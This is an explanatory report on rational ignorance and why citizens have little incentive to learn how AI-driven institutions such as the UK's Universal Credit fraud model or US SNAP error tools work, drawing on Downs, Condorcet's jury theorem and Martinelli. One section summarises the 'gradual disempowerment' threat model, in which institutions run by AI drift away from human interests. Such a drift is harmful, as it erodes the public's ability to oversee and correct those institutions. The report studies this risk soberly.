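# Rational ignorance and public understanding of AI-driven institutions

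## What rational ignorance means and which institutions are at issue

Rational ignorance means not learning something because the effort would outweigh the benefit to the person learning it. A shopper who picks a kettle without reading forty reviews is rationally ignorant about kettles, and the consequences are small. They are larger in politics, because millions of people can each have the same good reason to skip a subject that they will then vote on. Economists developed the idea for elections, but it also applies to the agencies and companies that voters and customers are supposed to keep in check. Many of these now use software to make or shape their decisions about people. This report calls such a body, public or private, an AI-driven institution, and calls its software an algorithmic decision system, whether the software follows fixed rules or uses a model learned from data.

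Rational ignorance is an idea from public choice theory, which uses the methods of economics to study political behaviour. The theory assumes that voters, politicians and officials are about as self-interested in politics as they are when shopping for a house or a car. The incentives in politics are different, however. In the encyclopedia entry *Public Choice*, Shughart compares a person buying a house, who bears the cost and gets the benefit of the choice, with the same person hoping for flood protection, which depends on enough neighbours voting to tax themselves for it.

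### Downs's argument

The American economist Anthony Downs made the argument in his 1957 book *An Economic Theory of Democracy* and in a journal article that previewed it the same year, *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*. The article (Downs, 1957) begins with the rule that, for any decision, more information is worth getting only if the improvement it brings is worth more than the time and trouble it takes. Even a free pamphlet takes time to read. A voter stands to gain the difference between living under the party that would suit him best and living under another, but his own vote brings him that gain only if it settles the election. Because this is so unlikely, the expected benefit of being informed is very small even when the stakes are large, and even a little effort can outweigh it. Downs concluded that political ignorance in a large democracy is a sensible response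 to circumstances rather than a sign of apathy.

Voters' ignorance is more than a private matter because, as Downs pointed out, the benefits of an informed electorate are indivisible, meaning that nobody can have a separate share of them. When most voters know which policies serve them, a government has to follow those policies or lose office, and everyone in the majority benefits, including people who never read a newspaper. One diligent reader cannot bring about those policies alone if most other voters know nothing. In either case, his reading takes up his evenings without changing the result. In a passage from his book that DBx (2017) reproduces on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, Downs wrote that the single vote is "lost in a sea of other votes" and that the individual therefore shirks his share of the effort. Since everyone can reason this way, the electorate stays ignorant even though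 most of its members would gain if all of them learned.

National defence raises the same problem, which states deal with by taxing everyone. Downs considered compelling people to become politically informed, but rejected the idea because it is hard to measure how informed someone is, people disagree about what a citizen ought to know, and the interference in private life would probably do more harm than the knowledge would do good. He thought the most any democracy had managed was to teach schoolchildren civics and history.

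The argument is less absolute than its conclusion suggests. Downs allowed for a stream of "free" information that people take in by living among others, such as from small talk or the car radio. He also wrote that a rational person might seek more information because they enjoy it, believe an election will be very close, want to sway other voters, or plan to lobby the government. The benefits he described also depend on informed voters broadly agreeing about what they want, which they may not.

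He also distinguished between lacking information and being ignorant. In a passage of the book that the study guide SuperSummary quotes, he writes that a man may understand a country's monetary system without knowing today's interest rate. That man lacks information, which is fairly easy to supply. Someone who does not know how the system works is ignorant in the stricter sense and needs education, which takes more effort. With algorithmic decisions, the difference in effort can be large. Reading that a model has flagged a certain number of people for fraud takes a minute, but learning what one can and cannot conclude from that number takes much longer.

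### Four things a citizen may know

"Understanding an institution" covers at least four kinds of knowledge: that a system exists, what it decides, how it decides, and who can change it. A person can have any of these without the others. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a system that illustrates the differences. The department pays Universal Credit, a benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants who need money before their first payment can ask for an advance.

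The public can find out that a system exists. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official record on the government's website, describes a machine-learning classifier (a program that learns from past cases how to sort new ones) that assesses the risk of each request for an advance before the department pays. The classifier is used on a large scale. DWP's fairness assessment of the model put advances to new claimants in 2024 to 2025 at 1.4 million, worth £0.8 billion in total.

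The model only selects requests for staff to review, which is a narrower role than a claimant might fear. Counsel magazine explains that it was trained on past fraudulent requests, gives each claimant a risk score, and flags those above a threshold. An official then decides whether the claimant gets the money. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter to MPs in which the department's top official said that staff had rejected around 7,000 requests over three years after the model flagged them, for a direct saving of less than £5 million. That is very few compared with 1.4 million advances in a single year. The figure also counts only rejections, so it leaves out honest claimants whose money came late because of a mistaken flag.

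How the model decides is much harder to find out. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens living in the UK, asked whether the model treated nationality or ethnic origin as a risk factor. According to IMA (2026), the department showed IMA staff data that satisfied them that nationality, "or similar", was not one, but the data is classified, so the watchdog could publish only the assurance and no details. Public Law Project, a legal charity, says that an automated system for detecting fraud in these advances discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. Both statements could be true. A model that never receives a person's nationality can still flag some nationalities more often if other facts about them resemble past fraud cases. A citizen who read only the watchdog's assurance could easily miss this.

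Finding out who can change the model takes some knowledge of institutions but none of machine learning. The official record lists the team that owns it. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning. Public Law Project reports that the department then promised to publish its analysis of bias. A voter who knew that this committee existed would know where to send a complaint.

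Even a member of parliament can have trouble getting answers on the simpler items. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records a written question from October 2026 asking how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what share the Department for Work and Pensions had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The department replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures requested. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to pick Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. The two accounts are consistent, because a review is not a fraud investigation and a flag that a person checks first is not a direct referral. But someone who heard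 only the first would probably have concluded that AI played no part in choosing which claims to check.

### How far AI runs decisions now

Other governments are moving in the same direction, largely for financial reasons. In *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, a Newsweek report from late 2026, Blake names Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia among the American states that have invested in AI to analyse cases in SNAP, the food-assistance programme, and flag possible problems. About 36 million people receive SNAP. Under a new federal law, most states with payment error rates of at least 6 per cent will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of benefit costs. The national error rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 per cent. Most of these errors are unintentional, and they include underpayments.

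Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for older people, has an AI-driven scheme for prior authorisation, the step in which an insurer approves a treatment before agreeing to pay for it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued the government in March 2026 for information about the scheme. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) reports on documents the group has since received. A patient could know that the scheme existed, but learning more about it took a lawsuit.

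South Africa went further than flagging. In 2020 it introduced a digital system to work out which applicants qualified for a payment called the Social Relief of Distress grant. The High Court has since ruled that this automated vetting was unconstitutional and invalid. A think tank and a civil society movement brought the case, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley. The government appealed, and as of August 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal had not yet heard the appeal.

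There is less evidence about private decisions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues wrote in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), a paper on the long-run risks of AI, that algorithms had taken over a small share of economic choices, in product recommendation, trading and logistics, and that people still made most of the rest. This was a judgement, not based on a count, and the share has presumably grown since.

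In the British example and in SNAP tools, AI sorts and flags cases but does not run the institutions. Selecting cases is still a real power. An official who reviews only the cases the software flags has no occasion to question those it let through, and a flag may make a claimant wait longer whatever the official decides.

### Why public understanding might matter

An informed public matters partly for a familiar reason, which is that voters who misread what an agency does will reward and punish the wrong politicians. Kulveit and colleagues give a less familiar reason. They argue that people keep governments and markets roughly in line with what they want in two ways. They do so explicitly, through actions such as voting, strikes, boycotts and consumer choice. They also do so implicitly, because large institutions have always needed workers, taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, who can work slowly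 or refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence may matter more in the case of states, and that it would weaken if AI did the work instead. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and so have less reason to listen to them. They call the process gradual disempowerment. In their account, institutions can drift away from human interests even while each AI system does what its operator specified.

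SNAP shows on a small scale how this could happen. Suppose a state uses software to find payment errors, and the software does this correctly. A financial executive whom Blake interviewed pointed out that stricter checks could also cut a state's spending by making benefits harder to get for people who qualify. An engineer would find no fault, because nothing has malfunctioned. Someone would have to know what the system was for and notice that it was also doing something else.

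Voters have been poorly informed for as long as there have been mass elections, yet democracies have coped. Part of the explanation may be that the implicit hold never required anyone to understand anything. A clerk who balks at an absurd rule protects people who have never heard of it. If AI replaces the clerks, more of the burden falls on voting and complaint, which require knowledge that Downs gives reasons to expect most people won't acquire. Kulveit and colleagues expect that, at the same time, the complexity of AI-driven government will make its decisions harder for citizens to understand or criticise. Their proposed remedies include requiring AI outputs to meet high standards of human understandability and creating AI delegates to argue for people's interests.

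This forecast is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises it, along with a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and points out that such accounts commonly assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. One can doubt the predicted catastrophe and still accept the forecast's first step, that an institution can come to serve people badly even when every part of it is working.

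### Two expectations about AI assistants

AI may also change how much people know to begin with, for example by changing their jobs. *The Division of Understanding* (2026) argues that modern economies push workers towards the knowledge that makes production efficient rather than the knowledge they need as citizens. If AI takes over narrow specialist tasks, people move into work that requires a view of the whole system and understand complex issues better. They understand less if AI takes over coordination, because they move into narrower work.

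A more direct route is the AI assistant, a chatbot that answers whatever its user asks. Some researchers expect assistants to make learning cheap. Ash, Galletta and Opocher, in *BallotBot*, a study of a chatbot for Californian ballot measures, start from the possibility that such tools significantly lower the cost of collecting political information. The New Republic relays the case of a man in Baltimore who spent something like 20 hours researching one ballot and, with Anthropic's chatbot Claude summarising every candidate, an hour on the next. (By Downs's reckoning the 20 hours were already hard to explain.)

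The rival expectation is that assistants make learning seem unnecessary. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a theoretical model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, in which AI gives people good advice on their immediate decisions and so weakens their reason to learn. The general knowledge that a community builds from many people's efforts to learn then erodes. The New Republic also gives an example of this kind, in which a woman in Los Angeles County photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. She may have chosen as well as the man in Baltimore, but if she took away only the answer, she had little basis for noticing a bad one.

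## What one citizen gains from understanding an AI-run institution

If the man in Baltimore spent 20 hours reading only to get a better government, the reading could help only if it changed his vote for the better and that vote decided a result. His motive would be instrumental, meaning that he read in order to change an outcome. People also follow politics for enjoyment or out of loyalty to a side, and this reasoning doesn't apply to the hours they spend for those reasons.

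### The calculation

The usual formula is about voting rather than learning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016) sets it out, a vote is worth the difference in value between two candidates, times the chance that the vote is decisive, minus the cost of voting. Learning needs one more term, because someone who has read nothing may pick the better candidate anyway:

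value of learning = p × q × V − C

Here p is the pivotal probability, the chance that one vote decides the election, and q is how much study improves the voter's chance of picking the better candidate. If ten hours of study raise that chance from 60 to 70 per cent, q is 0.1. V is how much more the better outcome is worth than the worse one, and C is the cost of learning.

Decent estimates of p exist for American presidential elections. A vote decides the presidency only if the voter's state is necessary for a majority in the electoral college and the state's own count ties. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used forecasts from a week before the 2008 election to multiply the chance that a state would be necessary by the chance that it would tie if it were necessary. The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the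 result. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where a vote counted most, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

Suppose a voter values ten hours of her time at 200 dollars, q is 0.1, and the better outcome would be worth 1,000 dollars to her. If her vote were certain to decide the election, ten hours of study would be worth 100 dollars. With a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it, the study is worth about 0.0002 cents, far less than the value of her time. For her to break even, the better outcome would have to be worth 120 billion dollars to her.

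Even in a town election where her chance of deciding the outcome was 1 in 10,000, the same study would bring her only one cent. Cowen and Tabarrok explain in their economics textbook (Macmillan) that the outcome depends mostly on what other people do, so studying politics has little concrete return even when it changes a person's vote.

### How small the chance is

Some published values of p are so small that they would settle the question for everyone, selfish or not. *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (Barnett, 2020) discusses an example from the philosopher Jason Brennan, in which a candidate's victory is worth 33 billion dollars to the public, 122 million people vote, and each has a 50.5 per cent chance of choosing her. The expected value of one vote for her is then a fraction of a dollar with more than 2,600 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. If each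 voter's chance of choosing her is exactly 50 per cent instead, a vote is worth over a million dollars.

Barnett traces the error to the binomial model, which treats each voter as an independent toss of the same weighted coin. Over millions of tosses, chance variation mostly cancels out, so under the model a candidate with a half-point lead is practically certain to win. Real forecasts are wrong far more often than they would be if the model were right.

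Barnett's own estimate is much simpler. In his example, there is one voter and a million others, and the favourite's opponent has at least a 10 per cent chance of winning. Barnett assumes that when a favourite fails to get a majority, she comes within ten points of her opponent at least half the time. By his count, 11 of the 12 upsets in US Senate races from 2010 to 2018 were that close. So there is at least a 5 per cent chance that the favourite gets between 45 and 50 per cent of the vote. That range contains about 50,000 possible counts, and the exact tie is the one closest to what the polls predicted, so he assumes it is at least as likely as any other. The chance of a tie is therefore at least 5 per cent divided by 50,000, which is 1 in a million, or roughly one over the number of voters. The philosopher Toby Ord reaches a similar bound in *A new argument for estimating the probability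 that your vote will be decisive* (2024), for single-level elections that are not foregone conclusions.

In *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, Liron and Enoch (2023) dispute the assumption about the tie. If pollsters have either reached some hard-to-reach group of voters or missed it entirely, the favourite may be likely to get about 52 per cent of the vote or about 48, with 50 less likely than either. A last-minute event, or a leader whose followers switch together, could have the same effect. They offer evidence that such cases occur but none on how often, so they weaken Barnett's bound without replacing it. A major election that came down to one vote might also go to the courts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, citing the legal scholar Ilya Somin.

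A selfish voter can ignore whether her chance of deciding an election is 1 in a million or 1 in a billion, because her expected benefit is negligible either way. The difference matters a great deal to someone who votes for other people's sake.

### Voting for everybody's benefit

The economist Aaron Edlin, with Gelman and the political scientist Noah Kaplan, argued in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007) that people can rationally vote to improve the well-being of others. A national result affects the whole country, so a public-spirited voter should multiply V by the population. The Star Tribune's *Statistically speaking, does it make sense for you to vote?* compares a vote to a lottery ticket. If the better candidate would bring each of 300 million Americans the equivalent of $100, the prize is $30 billion, and odds of 1 in 10 million are rather good. Ord points out that the size of the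 country roughly cancels out, because a larger electorate makes a decisive vote less likely but raises the number of people who benefit from it.

The same reasoning raises the return on learning. If the better outcome is worth 1,000 dollars to each of 340 million people, the ten hours of learning that were worth 0.0002 cents to a selfish voter are worth about 567 dollars to the public, well above their cost of 200 dollars. If it is worth only 100 dollars to each person, the ten hours are worth about 57 dollars, which is less than they cost, and she should have spent them on something else. The table applies the 2008 chances to a population of 340 million, and includes a voter who cares about strangers only a thousandth as much as about herself.

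| What the better outcome is worth | Return on ten hours, average voter | Return in the four states where a vote counted most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dollars to the voter alone | 0.0002 cents | 0.001 cents |
| 1,000 dollars to each person, strangers counted at a thousandth | 57 cents | 3.40 dollars |
| 100 dollars to each person, all counted equally | 57 dollars | 340 dollars |
| 1,000 dollars to each person, all counted equally | 567 dollars | 3,400 dollars |

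So altruism can make learning worthwhile if people have enough of it. The discount of a thousandth comes from Somin's *Knowledge about Ignorance* (2006), which argues that it is often rational to vote but irrational to become well informed. The blog Liberty Corner (2007) reproduces his worked example to attack it. In the example, a voter has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the election, and the better candidate is worth 5,000 dollars to each citizen. A mildly altruistic voter then gets 15 dollars of value from a vote that costs her 10. Ten hours of learning cost her 100 dollars, which is worthwhile only if the better candidate is worth at least 33,333 dollars to each citizen, assuming the learning guarantees a correct choice. With a q of 0.1, that figure would be ten times higher.

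Lindgren, another legal scholar, objected in *Rational Voting* that these numbers imply absurd generosity. A voter who got 15 dollars of value from a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the election would have to value certain victory at 1.5 billion dollars. Somin replied that generosity does not scale up, since a person who gives 100 dollars to charity may well refuse to give 50,000 dollars to do 500 times as much good. That seems true of people. It also means generosity is less likely to motivate learning, which is a bigger sacrifice than voting.

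There is some evidence that voting does not lead people to learn more about politics. In *A Test for the Rational Ignorance Hypothesis*, de Leon and Rizzi (2013) studied Brazil, where voting is compulsory for some citizens and voluntary for others, depending on their date of birth. Voting had no effect on how much people knew about politics or how much political information they consumed. Downs would have predicted this result, but people who wrongly believed they already knew enough would behave the same way.

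The other terms are less certain than p. The average voter in the table breaks even when the better outcome is worth about 353 dollars per person, and nobody can value a presidency that precisely. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (2020) argues that people who defend voting as an efficient way to do good often just assign a subjective value to the difference between candidates, which they would never do when choosing a charity.

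A q of 0.1 for ten hours may also be too high. The philosopher Christopher Freiman, cited by Econlib, compares filling in a ballot well to taking the SAT, the American college entrance test, which takes a few hours to sit but years to prepare for. If ten hours improved the voter's chance by only 0.01, the 567 dollars would fall to 57.

Freiman also argues, in Bet On It's *A Quick Argument Against Voting*, that most people should move the time they spend on politics to more effective kinds of private altruism. Someone who wants to do good and spends ten hours reading therefore gives up the good they could have done in that time, which may be worth much more than 200 dollars.

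Liberty Corner objects to Somin that voters have often seen enormous differences between candidates without doing any research, as with Roosevelt and Landon in 1936. This is a fair point, and it weakens the case for studying. When the stakes are large and obvious, V is high but reading adds little to q. Reading adds most when the stakes are large and hidden. This may be true of some algorithmic decision systems, where a great deal can depend on a threshold that no candidate ever mentions.

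The altruistic argument does give citizens a reason to learn rather than merely vote. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a vote with a real chance of doing good has the same chance of doing harm. A voter who is no better than chance at picking the better candidate adds nothing, on average, by voting. She has to learn something before the large numbers in the table apply to her vote, or else leave the choice to others. Economists use models of many voters to study the separate question of how many informed voters an electorate needs.

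### From a vote to a model

The figures so far concern the choice of a president, but voters don't choose a fraud model directly. For a vote to change one, the winning party has to take an interest in the system, the agency has to act on that interest, and the vendor or in-house team has to make a change that does what the politicians wanted. If each of these happens half the time, which is a generous assumption, all three happen one time in eight. The 567 dollars then fall to 71, which no longer covers the cost of the reading.

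A vote also covers every issue at once. A British voter might spend her ten hours studying the DWP's model for benefit advances and become convinced that it flags older people too often. This would change her vote only if the parties differed over the model by enough to outweigh her views on their plans for tax and hospitals, and neither party may well have said anything about it. The ten hours may therefore barely improve her chance of picking the better government, however well she comes to understand the model.

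The stakes per person are also small. The model's direct saving of under £5 million comes to about 7 pence for each person in the UK. If a voter's chance of deciding an election is one divided by the population (a rough guide at best, because Britain votes by constituency), an altruist's return on learning is q times the average stake per person. With a q of 0.1, that is less than a penny. Even if the harm to honest claimants were a hundred times the saving, ten hours of study would return about 70 pence.

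A citizen's knowledge can concern more people if she studies something broader than one model. Rules about when any agency must explain or review an automated decision affect everyone who deals with the state, and a party might actually have a policy on them. Besides voting, she can write to a member of parliament or send evidence to a committee that is already looking into a system, which surely has a better chance of making a difference than a vote's 1 in 60 million. Most people never write such a letter, and a useful one takes more knowledge than a vote does. Still, for someone who intends to understand a particular system, complaining looks like a better use of that knowledge than voting.

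### Knowledge that goes out of date

What a citizen learns about a constitution may serve her for decades. If ten hours of study remain useful through five elections, she has spent two hours per election. Software changes faster than a constitution. An agency can retrain a model on newer cases, move the threshold at which it flags someone, or replace the vendor, all without having to tell the public. If half of what she knows about a system goes out of date each year, only a sixteenth of it is still accurate at an election four years later, and she has to check to find out which part that is.

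Her knowledge can also fall behind when an agency adds something new. A voter who had studied the DWP's advances model in autumn 2026 would have known nothing about the other model the department was testing to select Universal Credit claims for review.

Downs's distinction between information and understanding helps explain why some knowledge goes out of date faster. The threshold in a risk model is information, and it may change by next spring. Someone who understands that a model can disadvantage a nationality without ever receiving anyone's nationality, or that a low error rate can mean thousands of mistakes across more than a million cases, will still be right after the next update. Knowing which committee examines the department's spending should also stay useful for years. A citizen with ten hours to spend would do better to put most of them into such lasting knowledge, though it takes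 more effort to acquire and will not tell her what the department's software did last month.

### What a refused claimant has reason to learn

People who learn almost nothing before an election often do careful research before a purchase. In Cato Unbound's *Why Ignorant Voting is Rational* (2013), part of an exchange with the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman, Somin points to cars, laptops and televisions, which people study more seriously than political issues. A buyer gets what she chooses, so p, the probability that her choice decides the outcome, is 1. Friedman agreed that people would also learn more if they sat on a jury or on a small committee that picked the president, but he thought this was because they would have to explain their views to others. Somin answered that jurors need not explain anything, and that shoppers explain themselves even less. The shopping example seems to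 favour Somin, although a car is also much easier to judge than a government.

A person refused by an agency is more like the car buyer than the voter. The average advance in 2024 to 2025 was about £570, according to the DWP. If a claimant is refused an advance of that size, and an evening spent reading about how to challenge the decision raises her chance of getting it by 10 percentage points, the evening is worth about £57 to her. That benefit doesn't depend on altruism or an election. If she has rent to pay, the money may be worth much more to her than its face value.

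Her reasons to learn are limited to her own case, however. She wants to know which fact about her looked wrong, what document would correct it, and which official can reverse the decision. Finding out how often the model flags people who have done nothing wrong, or whether it flags some nationalities more than others, would take far longer and would probably not bring her money any sooner. That knowledge would mostly help later applicants, who would benefit without having done the reading, just as other voters do in Downs's argument. Once the department pays her, she has no private reason to keep learning.

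Sometimes the best ground for a challenge is a fault in the system, which gives a citizen both private and civic reasons to learn about it. This was true in the South African case over grant vetting, but organisations brought that case. For one applicant, proving a general fault would probably have taken more work than the grant was worth.

Somin's preferred remedy is to let people make more decisions alone. *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* gives the example of moving house. Someone choosing where to live has far more reason to learn about local policies than she would before voting on them, because her choice settles where she lives. The same approach might work for some private AI-driven institutions. A tenant who dislikes how one landlord's software screens applicants can look for another landlord, provided that the others do not all use the same software. But a Universal Credit claimant has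 only one department to apply to, and can avoid its model only by leaving the country or giving up the benefit.

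## Whether an electorate can choose well when its members know little

A claimant who cannot avoid an agency's software depends on what other voters do about it. Millions of voters who each know next to nothing may still choose well together, because only a majority has to favor the better option. Downs expected little from them because he thought that an electorate of ignorant people would be ignorant as a whole, but that doesn't necessarily follow.

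### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument that an electorate can choose well even when its members know little comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Suppose that one of two options is better, that every voter has the same chance of picking it, above one half, and that the voters are independent, so that learning one voter was right doesn't change the odds that another was. Condorcet proved that the majority's chance of being right then rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann compare the voters to repeated tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth.

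A majority vote can be reliable even when each voter is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, if each of 9,999 voters is right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 97.7 per cent of the time. If each is right 50.5 per cent of the time, the figure is about 84.1 per cent. Seventeen voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time do roughly as well as 7,000 who are each right 50.5 per cent of the time.

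A more familiar version of the argument is that random errors cancel out. Suppose one voter in a hundred knows which of two options is better and the rest decide by coin toss. In an electorate of a million, the 10,000 who know put the better option about 5,000 votes above half, while chance typically moves the count among the other 990,000 by about 500, so the better option practically always wins.

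Political scientists have made a similar case for opinion polls. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (Althaus, 2003) discusses the best-known version, by Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, who argued that collective opinion is stable and sensible even when individual answers are erratic. They thought the public's collective view on how many missiles nuclear deterrence requires should be as sound as its view on prayer in schools. By the same reasoning, the public's collective view on where to set the threshold in a fraud model should also be sound. Althaus objected that there was little direct evidence that combining opinions improves them.

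### Errors that voters share

Errors cancel only if they point in different directions. If the 99 per cent who don't know pick the better option 49 per cent of the time instead of 50, it gets about 49.5 per cent of the total vote, and in a large electorate it almost always loses. The theorem then works in reverse, and extra voters make the wrong result more likely.

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in Cato Unbound's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006) that voters' errors normally lean in one direction. He cites a survey in which 41 per cent of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two biggest items in the federal budget, and only 14 per cent named Social Security, the state pension programme. People who were guessing would not have chosen foreign aid so much more often. In another survey, 47 per cent of the public thought "too many immigrants" was a major reason why the economy was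 not doing better, while 80 per cent of economists thought it was no reason at all.

Anyone can look up the answer to the budget question. For immigration, Caplan has to compare the public's answers with those of economists, who may share errors of their own. He checked whether economists' comfortable circumstances explained the gap between the two groups across the survey's questions, and found that adjusting for income, job security, gender and race shrank it only mildly. That makes self-interest a less likely explanation, but the economists could still be wrong.

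Althaus objects instead that some groups know more than others. Suppose half the country gains from a policy and half loses, but 60 per cent of the gainers and only 20 per cent of the losers know how it affects them. If everyone else guesses, the policy gets 60 per cent support even though the country is evenly split. The guesses do cancel out, but 80 per cent of the losers are guessing, so most of the losers' opposition is lost.

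Voters can make the same mistake without talking to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but people who have seen the same evidence will still tend to be right or wrong together. For example, people who knew only the DWP's written answer to parliament were likely to underestimate the role of AI in its checks, and adding more voters who knew only that answer would not have corrected the error. The same could happen if many voters relied on one AI model.

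Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) worked out how much of Condorcet's theorem still holds when voters share their evidence. They assume that the evidence is sometimes misleading, but that it is at least as likely to help by any given amount as to mislead by that amount. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but they no longer approach certainty. However many people vote, the majority's chance of being right can't exceed the chance that the evidence points the right way, plus half the chance that it points neither way. In one distribution plotted in the encyclopedia's supplement, a single voter is right about 60 per cent of the time on average, and the majority of an unlimited number of voters would be right about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent under Condorcet's original theorem.

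Condorcet himself wrote that a very large assembly cannot consist of very enlightened people, and that its members will probably combine much ignorance with many prejudices. *Ignorance and Naivete in Large Elections* (Martinelli, 2011) quotes the passage in French.

### When voters choose how much to learn

Treating each voter's accuracy as fixed is also a problem. If Downs was right, people learn less as the electorate grows, because each vote matters less. A larger electorate therefore has more votes but less knowledge behind each one. The economist César Martinelli worked out which effect is larger in *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?*, a 2003 working paper published in a journal in 2006.

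In the model, people vote on two options that seem equally good beforehand. Some are partisans who will vote for their own side regardless. Each of the others can buy a hint, which is right with probability 1/2 + x. If x is zero, the hint is worth no more than a coin toss, and if x is 1/2 it is always right. The hint costs C(x), and each further improvement costs more than the last. The right result is worth r to the voter, so she buys accuracy up to the point where

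chance of deciding the election × r = C′(x)

Here C′(x) is the marginal cost of accuracy, meaning the cost per unit of a tiny further improvement. As the electorate grows, the left side shrinks towards zero, so the voter stops at a level of accuracy where the marginal cost is also close to zero. Her x therefore falls towards zero, as Downs expected. But if the marginal cost is zero at x = 0, x never reaches zero, because her chance of deciding the election is never exactly zero.

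The result depends on how fast x, the amount by which a voter's chance of choosing the better option exceeds one half, falls as the electorate grows. With N voters and hardly any partisans, the better option gets about N × x votes more than half, while luck typically moves the count by about √N / 2. The better option therefore becomes almost certain to win in a large electorate only if x falls more slowly than 1/√N. In this model, a single voter's chance of deciding the election falls at about that rate, or faster if voters are well informed. The outcome then depends on how quickly the marginal cost of information rises from zero as a voter learns more.

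Martinelli's example is C(x) = x^γ, where a higher γ lowers the cost of small amounts of accuracy. With γ = 2, the marginal cost is proportional to x, so x falls in proportion to 1/√N. The lead and the luck then grow at the same rate, and the chance of a right result approaches about 0.74 if r is 1 and there are few partisans. If γ is above 2, x falls more slowly and the chance approaches 1. If γ is below 2, the chance approaches one half. In the table, the figures for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are Martinelli's, and the row for γ = 1.5 applies the same formula.

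| Cost of accuracy | Chance of a right result, 101 voters | 1,001 voters | As the electorate grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x^1.5 | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| x² | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| x³ | 95% | 98% | 100% |

With γ = 3 and a million voters, each voter would be right only about 50.15 per cent of the time, but the electorate would choose wrongly only about once in a thousand elections. People often use "rational ignorance" to mean both that individual voters learn almost nothing and that the election result is therefore no better than a coin toss. In Martinelli's model, the first claim holds but the second need not.

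When γ = 2, a voter deciding alone would acquire perfect information, because her choice would determine the outcome. The electorate, which is right 74 per cent of the time, therefore does worse than any of its unbiased members would do alone. As Downs would have expected, each voter acquires less accurate information than would be best for them all.

The model also implies that large elections should nearly always be almost tied, because voters go on learning only if the race is close, and they learn so little that it stays close. In the million-voter example, the better option wins by around 0.3 percentage points. Real winners are often several points ahead, so something other than such weak information must be moving a lot of votes.

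### When the first step has a price

Martinelli thought it quite reasonable to assume that the marginal cost of information starts at zero, since people come across political news in everyday life and would only need to pay a little attention. This seems right for prices or crime, but it is less convincing for algorithmic decision systems. They seldom come up in everyday news, and a voter may first have to find out that they exist.

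If even the smallest gain in accuracy costs something, nobody learns anything once the electorate exceeds a certain size. When all voters are uninformed and toss a fair coin, the chance that one vote decides an election with 2n + 1 voters is about 1/√(πn). Suppose the right choice is worth 1,000 dollars to each voter, and the first gains in accuracy above 50 per cent cost one cent per percentage point. Each percentage point is then worth 10 dollars times the chance of casting the deciding vote, so learning pays only while that chance is above 1 in 1,000. It falls below that at about 637,000 voters.

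If learning took a tenth of the effort, the largest electorate in which anyone would learn would be a hundred times larger, at about 64 million voters, because one voter's chance of deciding the election falls only with the square root of the number of voters. An American presidential election has more than twice that many voters, so nobody would learn anything even then.

One cent is also a very low estimate of what it costs the voter to gain the first percentage point. At the 20 dollars an hour used earlier for her time, one cent covers less than two seconds of reading. If she needs a minute, the threshold drops from 637,000 voters to fewer than 600.

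The model also gives each voter far too high a chance of deciding an election. For the roughly 130 million people who voted for president in 2008, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 14,000, whereas Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated 1 in 60 million for the average voter. The formula is a case of the binomial model that Barnett criticised, which makes almost every election a near tie when each vote is treated as a fair coin toss. If the chance is about one over the number of voters, as Barnett estimated, the threshold in the one-cent example is only 1,000 voters, and cutting the cost of learning to a tenth raises it only to 10,000.

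The threshold need not apply to an altruist, because the value she places on the right choice grows with the population. The model's most pessimistic result therefore applies to people who care only about their own gain.

### A few informed voters among many

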